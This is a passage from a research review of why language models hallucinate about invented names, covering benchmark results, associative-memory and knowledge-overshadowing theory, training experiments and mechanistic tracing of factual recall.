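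The largest models were often less reliable than smaller ones. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on questions about an invented entity's location fell from 33.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 16.1% for the 14-billion one, then rose to 43.1% for the 32-billion one. In *PhantomBench*, Llama's rate rose from 3.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model (release 3.1) to 36.2% for the 70-billion one (release 3.3). *HalluLens* tested both releases at 70 billion parameters on mixed-up species and drug names. Release 3.1 accepted 40.7% of the names as real and release 3.3 accepted 66.9%, while the 405-billion-parameter model from release 3.1 accepted only 11.5%. Some of Llama's increase in *PhantomBench* may therefore come from changes in training between releases rather than from size.

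Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B had a hallucination rate of 47.2%, compared with 90.1% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral 7B, did worse than the original (76.0% against 66.8%), and the legal model SaulLM did much worse on invented legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%).

GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, but Jung and Gonen scored only completed replies. At medium, the model often ran out of space before answering, and it completed about half of its replies to questions about where an invented entity was. The comparison therefore can't show whether longer reasoning reduced hallucination.

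Jung and Gonen also compared invented names with real ones that appear at most 15 times in the corpus. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.777 with those on rare real names, and 0.306 with those on common names, which appear at least 500 times. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names, for example by responding that they had no information or suggesting a typing error. Invented names are therefore a useful stand-in for rare real ones when testing whether a model will answer, but these results don't show that models get the details from the same sources in both cases.

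### Newer models and web search

Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated more often than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four types of question about invented entities.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models in August 2026, shortly before that autumn's model releases. They switched off web search and excluded replies that used a reasoning stage. A quarter of their 3,000 questions were about invented people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works. The rest covered recent events, obscure facts and documents with a missing value.

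Each model gets a combined score rather than an answer rate. For fabricated things, the formula reduces to 0.75*R* + 0.25(1 − *c*), where *R* is the share of questions on which the model abstained or hedged, and *c* is the average confidence, from 0 to 1, that it reported in its false answers. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score, 0.932, and the worst score was 0.106. Whatever the value of *c*, these scores imply that Claude 4 Sonnet gave unhedged answers to at most about 9% of the questions, and the worst model to at least about 86%.

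These limits rely on automatic labels. When Şenol and colleagues checked 560 replies to all four kinds of question, they found that the labels understated the share of abstentions and hedges by about 14 percentage points on average. Their rules also differ from those in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, which would count "Possibly Sidney Lumet" as a hallucination rather than as restraint.

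Claude 5 Sonnet gave unhedged wrong answers to 16.0% of all 3,000 questions, compared with 12.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude 5 Sonnet's combined score was still slightly higher, mainly because its stated confidence matched its accuracy better.

Web search seems to help. Jung and Gonen noticed that the chat versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which search before answering, often abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. They don't report how often, but they did check whether any of the invented names belonged to real things, which gives a rough indication of the effect of search. With Google Search, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that 4.6% of the sampled names existed, and some of those may be real. Without search, it treated about 7% of the same names as real when asked whether they existed. The comparison is loose because 150 of the searches failed or returned an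 empty reply.

Search may help less when an invented name resembles a real one. A search for "20 Angry Men" could easily return pages about "12 Angry Men", and the model would have to notice that they describe a different film. The document questions from Şenol and colleagues provide only limited evidence that it would. Models declined or hedged 96.6% of the time when the requested value was missing, but a visible "[REDACTED]" marked the gap, and search results have no such marker. Some models also did well on the documents but poorly on fabricated things. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first of 14 on the documents and tenth on fabrications.

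Jung and Gonen add that searching for a rare real term may return a few pages but not enough information for the model to answer well, and that search may work less well in languages other than English. Some organisations, such as those in health care or national security, can't let a model search the web.

### What the answers contained

Jung and Gonen print a few of the models' replies, which are the only way to tell whether the details came from something real. They asked three models where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened.

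Gemma 3 12B replied that the crash, which it also called the "North Tarrytown train disaster", happened in North Tarrytown, New York. This could be a splice, because the second name and specific place suggest a particular accident, and North Tarrytown is the former name of a real village. But Jung and Gonen present the reply as a hallucination and don't identify a real accident behind it, so the "North Tarrytown train disaster" may also be invented.

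Mistral 7B called the event "not widely known", then described a Delta shuttle train colliding with something at Los Angeles International Airport on 1 November 2017. Qwen 3 8B said there was no well-documented event of that name, but then mentioned a 2017 train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane. All three models connected "Delta Air" with Delta Air Lines, a real company based in Atlanta. The airport details fit the airline but don't point to one real accident. They look more like typical guesses based on half of the invented name.

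Qwen's reply also shows that a model can correctly doubt the invented thing and still add false information about something else. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of the 64, or 17.2%, contained something false or nonexistent. The sample is small, but it suggests that counting abstentions as safe replies overstates how reliable they are.

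Sometimes a model replaces the invented name with a real one without telling the user, which Jung and Gonen call silent substitution. For example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" may describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins involved in cell death. Each statement in the answer could be true of the complex, but a user who misses the change of name will attribute it to the invented term.

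To look for silent substitution, Jung and Gonen collected 3,656 hallucinated replies that never repeated the invented name exactly. In half of them, the closest name in the reply differed from the invented one by only a few characters. In 327 replies, this altered name existed in the corpus. They inspected 97 of these and judged that 54 were about the same concept with its spelling corrected and 29 were about a different concept. They left 14 undecided. Counting all 327 as abstentions would lower the average hallucination rate by only 0.45 points.

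That figure mainly shows that spelling variants don't distort the benchmark, and it gives little indication of how common splices are. Jung and Gonen couldn't reliably find substitutions that changed the name more, because their automatic search also picked up irrelevant phrases and replies that openly suggested another term. They also set aside any reply that repeated the invented name, as a typical splice does (for example, "20 Angry Men was directed by Sidney Lumet").

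### Does a closer name draw more answers?

If splices are common, models might answer more often when an invented name is closer to a real one. PhantomBench offers some evidence that they do. Jung and Gonen calculated how often seven open models hallucinated about each name across the four question types. This rate rose with the name's similarity to the real concept they had made it from. The rank correlation was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was positive in every model.

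Names to which a language model assigns a higher probability also drew more hallucinations, but the correlation was weak, at 0.19. This could happen without splicing, because a name that closely resembles a real one usually sounds more natural, and the model may be less likely to treat it as invented. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether the answers contain facts about the similar real thing.

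*HalluLens* found a larger difference between two kinds of invented name, but the difference is harder to interpret. The paper mixed parts of real animal, plant, bacteria and medicine names to make 8,000 new ones, such as the supposed animal "Penapis lusitanica". It also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and product brands, including a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and used a web search to remove names that already existed. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the mixed names as real but only 18.7% of those invented by models. All 13 models tested accepted more of the mixed names, although the paper's discussion reports the opposite.

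The mixed names contain pieces of real ones, which might explain the gap. But a model may also be more likely to accept an obscure plant than an unknown shop, regardless of the name. Scientific names also contain clues to an answer. When asked about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", one Claude model described it as a flowering plant native to Mexico. The second word honours Townshend Brandegee, a botanist who collected plants in Mexico, and several real species share it. The model could have produced the country from that word without drawing on any particular plant. A fair test of the name's effect would keep the type of thing the same and change only how closely its name resembles a real one.

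### Tracing facts back to their owners

In other settings, researchers have traced misplaced facts to particular real entities. In the earliest example here, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio in 2024, a set of 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They asked language models to write biographies based on Wikipedia passages, as in the Dick Hanley example.

The new metric groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the real person who best matches the group, and checks every statement against that person's page. In a biography of the explorer John Hemming, a model mixed in the school of one namesake and the physics degree of another. Every statement was true of some John Hemming, so the older metric gave the biography 100%, but the new one gave it 71%. In biographies that human annotators checked, the new scores were 8% to 16%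 lower than the old ones for Llama and Tulu, two open models of the time, while ChatGPT mixed people up less.

Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, traced similar mistakes in AI agents that look up several items before recommending or acting on one. They compared each agent's final claims with a record of what it had seen. In a telecom customer-service test, an agent running on Qwen3-32B made at least one unsupported claim of this sort in 54.1% of its runs, and every such claim matched something it had seen about a different item. In a shopping test, the most common source was the user's request. The agent claimed that the chosen product had a feature because the user had asked for it. The same could happen with an invented film if the user's question mentions a year or an actor.

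In both studies the researchers could identify the source because the facts were in the model's input. *Behavioral Testing* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) instead tested facts recalled from memory, using 49 names that belong to both a company and something else, such as Jaguar or Apple. After confirming that six models knew both meanings, the researchers asked questions that fit only one, such as a founding year, which fits the company but not the animal. Models answered 80% of the questions correctly, and 90.5% when the question included a hint such as the word "company". Without the hint, they got 85.4% right for the meaning they preferred and 74.5% for the other. The preferred meaning was usually the more popular one on Wikipedia, which is consistent with a wider tendency for frequent facts to displace rare ones. The study counted only correct answers, so it doesn't show how many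 wrong answers were facts about the other meaning.

No study appears to have systematically traced models' answers about invented names to the real things those facts belong to. PhantomBench could be a good starting point, because Jung and Gonen must have kept a record of each name's real source to measure how similar the two were. A researcher could ask a model the same question about an invented name and its source, and count how often the specific answers match. Comparing the answers about the invented name with those about other real names of the same type would show how many matches to expect from typical guesses alone.

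## Theory and controlled training: why a model returns the facts of a similar entity

Theory and small training experiments suggest why a model might give an invented thing the facts of the most similar real one. A network that stores many facts in the same weights responds to a new name partly according to how similar that name is to those it has learned. An invented film title that closely resembles a famous one can therefore lead the model to name the famous film's director.

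### A memory that answers by similarity

An associative memory stores pairs, each made up of a key and a value. For the film question, the key is a vector (a list of numbers) representing a title, and the value is a vector representing its director. The simplest version is linear and keeps all the pairs in one matrix:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

Each term is the grid of numbers obtained by multiplying every entry of a value v by every entry of its key k. To look up a title with key q, the memory multiplies W by q:

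Wq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + … + (k_N·q)v_N

The number k·q measures how similar two keys are. If all keys have length 1, k·q is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys with nothing in common. The output is therefore a mixture of all the stored directors, each weighted by how similar their film's title is to the one in the question. No step checks whether the title in the question is in the memory.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, use this idea to explain how transformers, the networks behind most language models, can store so many facts. They prove that when the keys and values point in random directions, a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns can store close to *d*² facts and return the right answer for each. If the keys had no overlap, the limit would be *d*. For *d* = 1,000, letting the keys overlap a little raises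 the limit from a thousand facts to close to a million, up to a logarithmic factor. The overlap means that every lookup also picks up traces of other facts, but with random keys these traces are small enough that the lookup still returns the right answer.

Film titles aren't random. For example, "20 Angry Men" and "12 Angry Men" share two of their three words. The proofs don't cover keys that overlap this much, or keys that the memory never stored. A small calculation with made-up numbers shows what the same kind of memory would do with such keys.

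### The film question as a calculation

Suppose a memory stores twelve films by twelve directors, whose value vectors are orthogonal. Each film's key is an equal mixture of three word vectors from its title, and the vectors for different words are also orthogonal. The films include "12 Angry Men" and Mstyslav Chernov's documentary "20 Days in Mariupol", whose key omits "in". The key for the made-up title "20 Angry Men" overlaps with the key for "12 Angry Men" by 2/3 and with the key for "20 Days in Mariupol" by 1/3. The other ten titles share no words with it.

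Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Here it multiplies each overlap by a scale, set to 6, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential is e⁴, or about 54.6, for Lumet, e², or about 7.4, for Chernov, and 1 for each of the other ten directors. The sum is 72.0, so Lumet's probability is 54.6/72.0, or 0.76.

| Title in the question | Lumet | Chernov | Each other director |
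|---|---|---|---|
| "12 Angry Men" (real) | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| "20 Angry Men" (invented) | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Invented title with no shared words | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Replacing "12" with "20" leaves the most likely answer unchanged and only partly lowers its probability. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell that anything is wrong. The drop in probability is an ambiguous warning, because the misspelt title "12 Angri Men" would give Lumet 0.83, which isn't much higher, and in that case Lumet is correct. The last row of the table resembles what *Contrastive Projection* found for invented names such as Halvard Kessler, which brought up no stored facts.

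The size of the drop depends on the type of memory. Nichani and colleagues also analyse memories built from MLP layers, which effectively raise each overlap to a power. If the power is 3, the overlap of 2/3 shrinks to 0.30 and the overlap of 1/3 to 0.04. Lumet's probability then falls to 0.34 for the invented title but is still 0.97 for the real one. Lumet remains the most likely answer, but its lower probability is a much clearer sign that the title is unfamiliar than with the earlier memory.

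Real models can give some words more weight than others. "Alien" and "Aliens" have different directors, so training should push their internal representations apart. There is no similar pressure to separate "12 Angry Men" from a title that never appears in the data.

### Typical guesses from the same memory

The same kind of memory can also produce typical guesses. Nichani and colleagues study a task in which each prompt contains a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", among irrelevant tokens. In one of their constructions, attention finds the two relevant tokens and adds their vectors, and the MLP layer maps the sum to an answer. If the subject were an invented film and the relation were "director", the relation's vector would still match every stored fact about directors. The memory would then score directors above capital cities, but no single director would stand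 out. If the invented title were close to a real one, the real film's director would score highest, and the result would be a splice instead of a typical guess.

Nichani and colleagues prove that, when there are many more subjects than relations, a simplified model first learns which answers go with each relation and ignores the subject. When prompted for the capital of France, it outputs the capital of a random country. They call this a "hallucination" stage, and it ends once the model learns the individual facts.

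*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* proposes a related explanation for models that have finished training. In a linear relation, the formula ô = W*s* + *b* leads from a subject's hidden state *s* to an answer, even when the subject is invented. A star's constellation is such a relation, and a model asked about the invented star Bolo-03459 answered "Scorpius". The formula fits company bosses less well, and for the invented company Dalete Systems the answer was "Golan Vekstein", apparently an invented person. The evidence is only a correlation, and neither answer clearly comes from a similar real entity. But the formula gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it could lead to Lumet for both "Angry Men" titles if their hidden states were close.

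Some associative memories can also return a blend of stored facts. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes memories that settle into stable states, most of which match stored facts. When stored facts interfere, new states can appear that resemble a combination of them but match none. A scholarly reference leaves more room for blending than a director's name does. One might expect such a state to produce the invented article credited to Schleider, Abel and Weisz, whose details come from one small area of psychology but from no single source.

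### When a common fact displaces a rare one

The film calculation weights all twelve films equally. In real training data, "12 Angry Men" appears far more often than most films, which could make a model more likely to return its facts.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, study prompts with several conditions. They say condition A overshadows condition B if the model answers almost as though B were absent, or p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A). When they asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions for the male version of the condition in OLMo's training corpus and none for the female version.

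In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens, so that they could control the training data. Each set contained common and rare statements that shared most of their tokens but had different answers. They illustrate the pattern with "Happy New", which is followed by "Year", and "Happy Groundhog", which is followed by "Day".

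They measured two probabilities. The recall rate, RR, is the chance that the model correctly gives the common answer to the common prompt. The hallucination rate, HR, is the chance that it gives the common answer to the rare prompt. Their main measure is the ratio R = HR/RR. If a model wrote "Year" 90% of the time after "Happy New" and 45% of the time after "Happy Groundhog", R would be 0.5. Dividing by RR corrects for how well the model learned the common fact.

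Zhang and colleagues varied three things:

- **Popularity (P)** is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, from 2:1 to 100:1.
- **Length (L)** is the length of the shared text plus the distinguishing part, divided by the length of the distinguishing part. In "The director of 20 Angry Men is", one word in seven separates the prompt from its real counterpart, so L is 7 if we count words instead of tokens.
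- **Size (S)** is the number of parameters in the model, from 160 million to 13 billion.

R rose linearly with the logarithm of popularity, following the formula R = α log(P/P_c), where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. The same pattern held for L and S, so larger models made more of these errors. This may be one reason why some large models did worse than smaller ones on PhantomBench, although those models also differed in how reluctant they were to answer.

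A logarithm grows without limit, but R should level off near 1, so the law can hold only over a limited range. The 2024 experiments show this levelling-off. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a 160-million-parameter model on artificial data, the relative rate rose from 46.6% at a ratio of 10:1 to 92.6% at 50:1, but only to 95.8% at 100:1. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 78.5% at 10:1 to 100% at 100:1.

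Within that range, the law has some predictive value. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models trained on random tokens, then used it to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about artificial facts. In one example, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and models tended to answer "Dubai" for the sixth. Across the tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the observed rate.

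### What the overshadowing theory proves

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern as overgeneralisation and support this with a mathematical bound. With most constants left out, the bound is:

error on new cases ≤ error in training + 2μ × (model flexibility) + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

Here *m* is the number of common statements, μ gets smaller as L grows, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. More common statements and longer shared text both lower the bound. Increasing the number of common statements from 2 to 100 divides the last term by about seven.

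But the bound applies to errors on the common fact. It shows that the model should apply the common pattern more reliably to new examples of that pattern. This doesn't imply that the model will also apply the pattern to the rare prompt. Zhang and colleagues infer that from the observed errors, which follow the same trend.

Applying these results to invented names requires a further inference. In every controlled test, the model had seen the correct answer to the rare prompt in training, so two learned facts competed. An invented film has no statements in the training data, so calculating P would require dividing by zero, and the fitted law gives no prediction. Arguably, overshadowing should be even stronger here, since no rival answer competes with Lumet. On the other hand, learning that "12" and "20" lead to different directors might be what teaches a model to attend to the number, and a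 chat model could decline to answer when it doesn't recognize a title.

Two examples from Zhang and colleagues come closer. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", and it named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. The donor is clearly Kaplan's paper, but the paper in the question also exists. They also described putting a dead cat into Schrödinger's box, the thought experiment about a cat whose fate depends on a radioactive atom. When the question was short, GPT-4o gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When they added more of the familiar description, it said 50%, the answer to the famous version. This is much like a splice, because the user has altered something well known and gets the answer for the original.

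*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a similar error with people. A prompt described Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, but the model's internal associations shifted towards Elon Musk, and "Musk" became by far the more likely completion. Ganor and Musk share a first name and several attributes, so the example doesn't show whether the name or the attributes mattered more.

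### Predicting and correcting overshadowing

If a word in the prompt is overshadowed, deleting it should barely change the model's output. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used this to predict errors before the model wrote anything. They reported an F1 score of up to 82%, where F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were right. That is near the top of their results, which range from about 42% to 84% depending on the model and task. A later version by Zhang and colleagues in 2025 predicted 18% to 53% of cases correctly, compared with at most about 5% when they asked the model whether it would make a mistake. The two studies used different measures, so the lower figures don't show that the method got worse.

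The 2025 paper also introduces a way to correct the errors, called CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge). It runs the model on the full prompt X and on a version X′ with the suspected word hidden. Among reasonably likely tokens, it then favours those with the largest value of

log p(token | X) − log p(token | X′)

This boosts answers that depend on the hidden word. With Llama 2, CoDA raised accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% on a task that asked for familiar proverbs with a changed last word, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on questions about documents in which one name had been replaced with another.

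However, CoDA assumes that the neglected word leads to the right answer, which is never true of an invented film. In the film calculation, removing "20" from the key raises Lumet's probability from 0.76 to 0.83 and lowers Chernov's from 0.10 to 0.015. The subtraction therefore favours Chernov, whose film also has "20" in its title. The correction would replace one donor with another instead of making the model abstain.

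### Models trained on artificial biographies

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested names that were absent from training. They created 64,000 artificial people, each with a full name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current location. They trained a small transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of these people, varying the wording and sentence order each time.

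The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned which values were common for each attribute, such as the possible universities. Its performance then plateaued for a period almost proportional to the number of people, while it developed the attention patterns that connect an attribute to a name. It learned facts about individuals only after this plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people it had never seen. The best it could do for them was to spread its probability over all the options, giving 0.5% to each of 200 equally likely universities, for example. The model came close to this during the plateau, but as soon as it began to learn individual facts, it started giving confident wrong answers about unseen people. Nichani and colleagues call the earlier stage, when a model ignores the subject, "hallucination", but in this experiment hallucinations appear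 later, when the model has started to use the name.

Guessing typical values therefore doesn't fully explain the result. Zucchet and colleagues drew the attributes at random, independently of the names, so a model that only guessed from the overall distribution would not favour one university for a particular unfamiliar person. Something about the name must have led the model to a specific answer, as we would expect from an associative memory. The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had been trained on, as in the film calculation.

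Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data influence the model's predictions for unseen people, and what kind of similarity matters. They suggest that adding people without adding neurons would bring the keys closer together, making unseen people harder to tell apart from known ones.

Their data could help answer the question. They drew first and middle names from a list of 900 and last names from a list of 1,000. If every name on a list was equally likely to be drawn, each unseen person would share one name, in the same position, with about 200 people from training. Roughly a fifth of the unseen people would share two of their three names with at least one person from training, the same overlap as between the two "Angry Men" titles. A researcher could check whether the model gives these unseen people the university of the person who shares two of their names more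 often than chance. This would test directly for splices, with the donor's facts known exactly.

### Does the similarity of names cause the interference?

Further training is another way to test whether similar names share storage. When Zucchet and colleagues taught their model about new people, it lost facts about the old ones, mostly within the first few hundred steps. Its attention patterns stayed almost the same. They reproduced the main effects in a tiny network without attention, which suggests that the damage occurred in the feed-forward layers.

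Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a similar loss in a model trained on real text. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on a mixture of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before this training peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

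They then taught models facts about invented entities, giving some realistic names, such as the city "Bergadena", and others random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The damage grew sharply with the number of new facts when the names looked real, but stayed close to zero with random codes, even after a million new facts.

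This result is hard to explain if the model is running out of capacity to store facts, since a million facts about codes should use up capacity too. It also counts against the idea that training on unfamiliar facts merely teaches a model to answer every question, because that should happen with any kind of name. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that facts interfere when their representations overlap.

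Splices require influence in the other direction, from a real entity to an invented one. A linear memory predicts influence in both directions, because k·q is the same whichever key comes first. But Kaplan and colleagues measured only what happened to known facts after the model had learned about invented names. They did not ask the model about invented names it had never seen.

It is also unclear what kind of overlap matters. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as semantic, meaning overlap in what the names represent, but *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) finds that errors caused by new facts spread more between contexts with similar wording than between contexts with related meanings. "Bergadena" differs from "Loc_fcfb42" in both wording and meaning, since it looks like a city's name and the model presumably treats it as one. One could separate the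 two effects by comparing "20 Angry Men" with an invented title that suggests a jury-room drama but shares no words with the real film's title.

The same paper reports that learning new facts reduces a model's attention to the key entities in a prompt. A model that gives less weight to the title would rely more on the rest of the question, which could make it more likely to produce a typical guess than a splice.

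### Training and grading that reward guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up because training and grading reward guessing. This rival account doesn't depend on how a model stores facts.

They start with the base model, before developers train it to chat. They compare producing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can do the second task if we count a statement as true when the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that

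generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The generation error is the share of the model's output that is false, and the classification error is how often it misjudges statements in an even mixture of true and false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ is the gap between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies at one threshold. Ordinary training tends to make δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If a model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it must often state false ones.

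For facts with no pattern, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. An earlier version of the result appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version covered only text generated without a prompt and counted a statement as true if it could occur in the source documents. The 2025 version adds prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

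Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to select models that guess.

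They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Guessing would then raise the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points. At that target, if the memory in the film calculation used its probabilities as its chance of being right, it would name Lumet for "12 Angry Men", at 0.97, and abstain for "20 Angry Men", at 0.76. With a target of 0.75, it would name Lumet for both.

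### Why answer, and why Lumet?

The incentive account plausibly explains why a model answers at all. A benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining is unlikely to include questions about invented films, since no model could score on them. But a model that has learned to guess about obscure real films will also guess about invented ones if it can't tell them apart. In PhantomBench, models that abstained more on rare real names also tended to abstain more on invented ones, which fits this explanation.

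The theorem about base models applies less directly to invented entities because it assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training data. A question about a film that nobody has written about does not. Good calibration on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on invented names, and Zucchet and colleagues found that their model was overconfident about people it hadn't seen in training. Kalai and colleagues mention unusual prompts as a separate source of error.

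Their account also doesn't explain which wrong answer a model gives. It doesn't rely on any feature of transformers, and it counts all false answers alike, whether the answer is Lumet, Chernov or a made-up director. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. These look like guesses with no fixed source, whereas the memory in the film calculation would return Lumet about three times out of four.

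The two explanations are compatible, but they predict different effects. Rewarding abstention should make a model decline more often when asked about "20 Angry Men", but it needn't change which director the model names when it does answer. Changing the title to one that doesn't resemble a famous film's should make Lumet a less common answer, even if the model answers just as often.

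## Tracing how a stored fact is recalled from a name

If "20 Angry Men" leads a model to Sidney Lumet because it resembles a real title, the resemblance must affect some step in how the model gets from the title to the answer. Researchers have traced these steps for facts about real things. In the usual account, MLP layers add facts at the name's last token, and later attention heads move the requested fact to the prompt's final token.

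### Damaging a name and repairing it

Much of this account goes back to causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the normal run, the model predicted "Seattle". In the damaged run, they added random noise to the vectors for the name's tokens, which usually led to a wrong answer. In the repaired run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its normal value. They then compared the probabilities of the right answer:

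total effect = P(normal) − P(damaged)

indirect effect = P(repaired) − P(damaged)

Across 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the name's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the prompt's final token.

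Meng and colleagues also restored early hidden states while holding the MLP outputs at their damaged values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, so those layers seem to work by feeding the MLP layers above them. Holding the attention outputs instead caused no similar loss. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model act as an associative memory, with the end of the name as the key. In such a memory, a similar key retrieves a weaker version of the same facts, as in the earlier film calculation.

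However, adding random noise to a name is different from changing a word in it. A closer test would treat "20 Angry Men" as the damaged version of "12 Angry Men". If the model splices, Lumet will still be its most likely answer, so the total effect will be small and there will be little to repair. In that case, an invented title that doesn't resemble a real one would be a more useful comparison.

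### From the name to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the order of the steps by which GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J recall a fact. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

Researchers blocked the final token from attending to chosen words across several neighbouring layers. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. The final token therefore receives the relation expressed by the other words before it receives the facts about the named subject.

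Geva and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into a ranking of words, to see what information a name's last token contains. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Across many names, the share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to almost 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

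The MLP layers bring up wrong associations as well as correct ones. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". This is a single example, and the logit lens is only approximate, but it suggests that even a real name can bring up facts about related entities.

In GPT-2 XL, attention then extracted the answer. For 68.2% of the prompts, the eventual answer was the top word in some attention layer's output at the final token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Just before this extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words favoured at the name's last token, so the attention heads do much more than copy the most prominent fact.

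Some attention heads also store facts. In 30% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked one of the name's tokens to the answer. A link from "Angry" to Lumet would also work for "20 Angry Men", since it wouldn't depend on the whole title. However, the method analyses tokens in isolation, whereas heads in a running model receive hidden states that earlier layers have already changed.

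### Do newer models work the same way?

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of analysis on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, using 100 facts that the models recalled correctly. GPT and Llama models again relied on early MLP layers. But in a small Qwen 2.5 model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs at the name's last token had more effect than restoring MLP outputs.

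The evidence for this difference is mixed. Holding the Qwen models' early attention outputs at their damaged values barely weakened the repair, but switching off attention across five layers at a time suggested that attention was important. Choe and colleagues trust the second test more and conclude that these models store facts in early attention layers. But early attention also carries information from the first tokens of a name to its last token, so restoring it may only repair the name. That explanation would fit better with the findings of Yona and colleagues, who found neurons for particular entities in the MLP layers of a larger Qwen 2.5 model.

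In theory, either attention or an MLP layer could select which attribute to recall. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes two networks that can recall the same facts. In one, attention mixes the tokens evenly and an MLP layer selects the attribute. The other has no MLP layer and uses a separate attention head for each relation. Models may therefore differ in where they attach a real fact to something that does not exist.

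### Adding up the name and the relation

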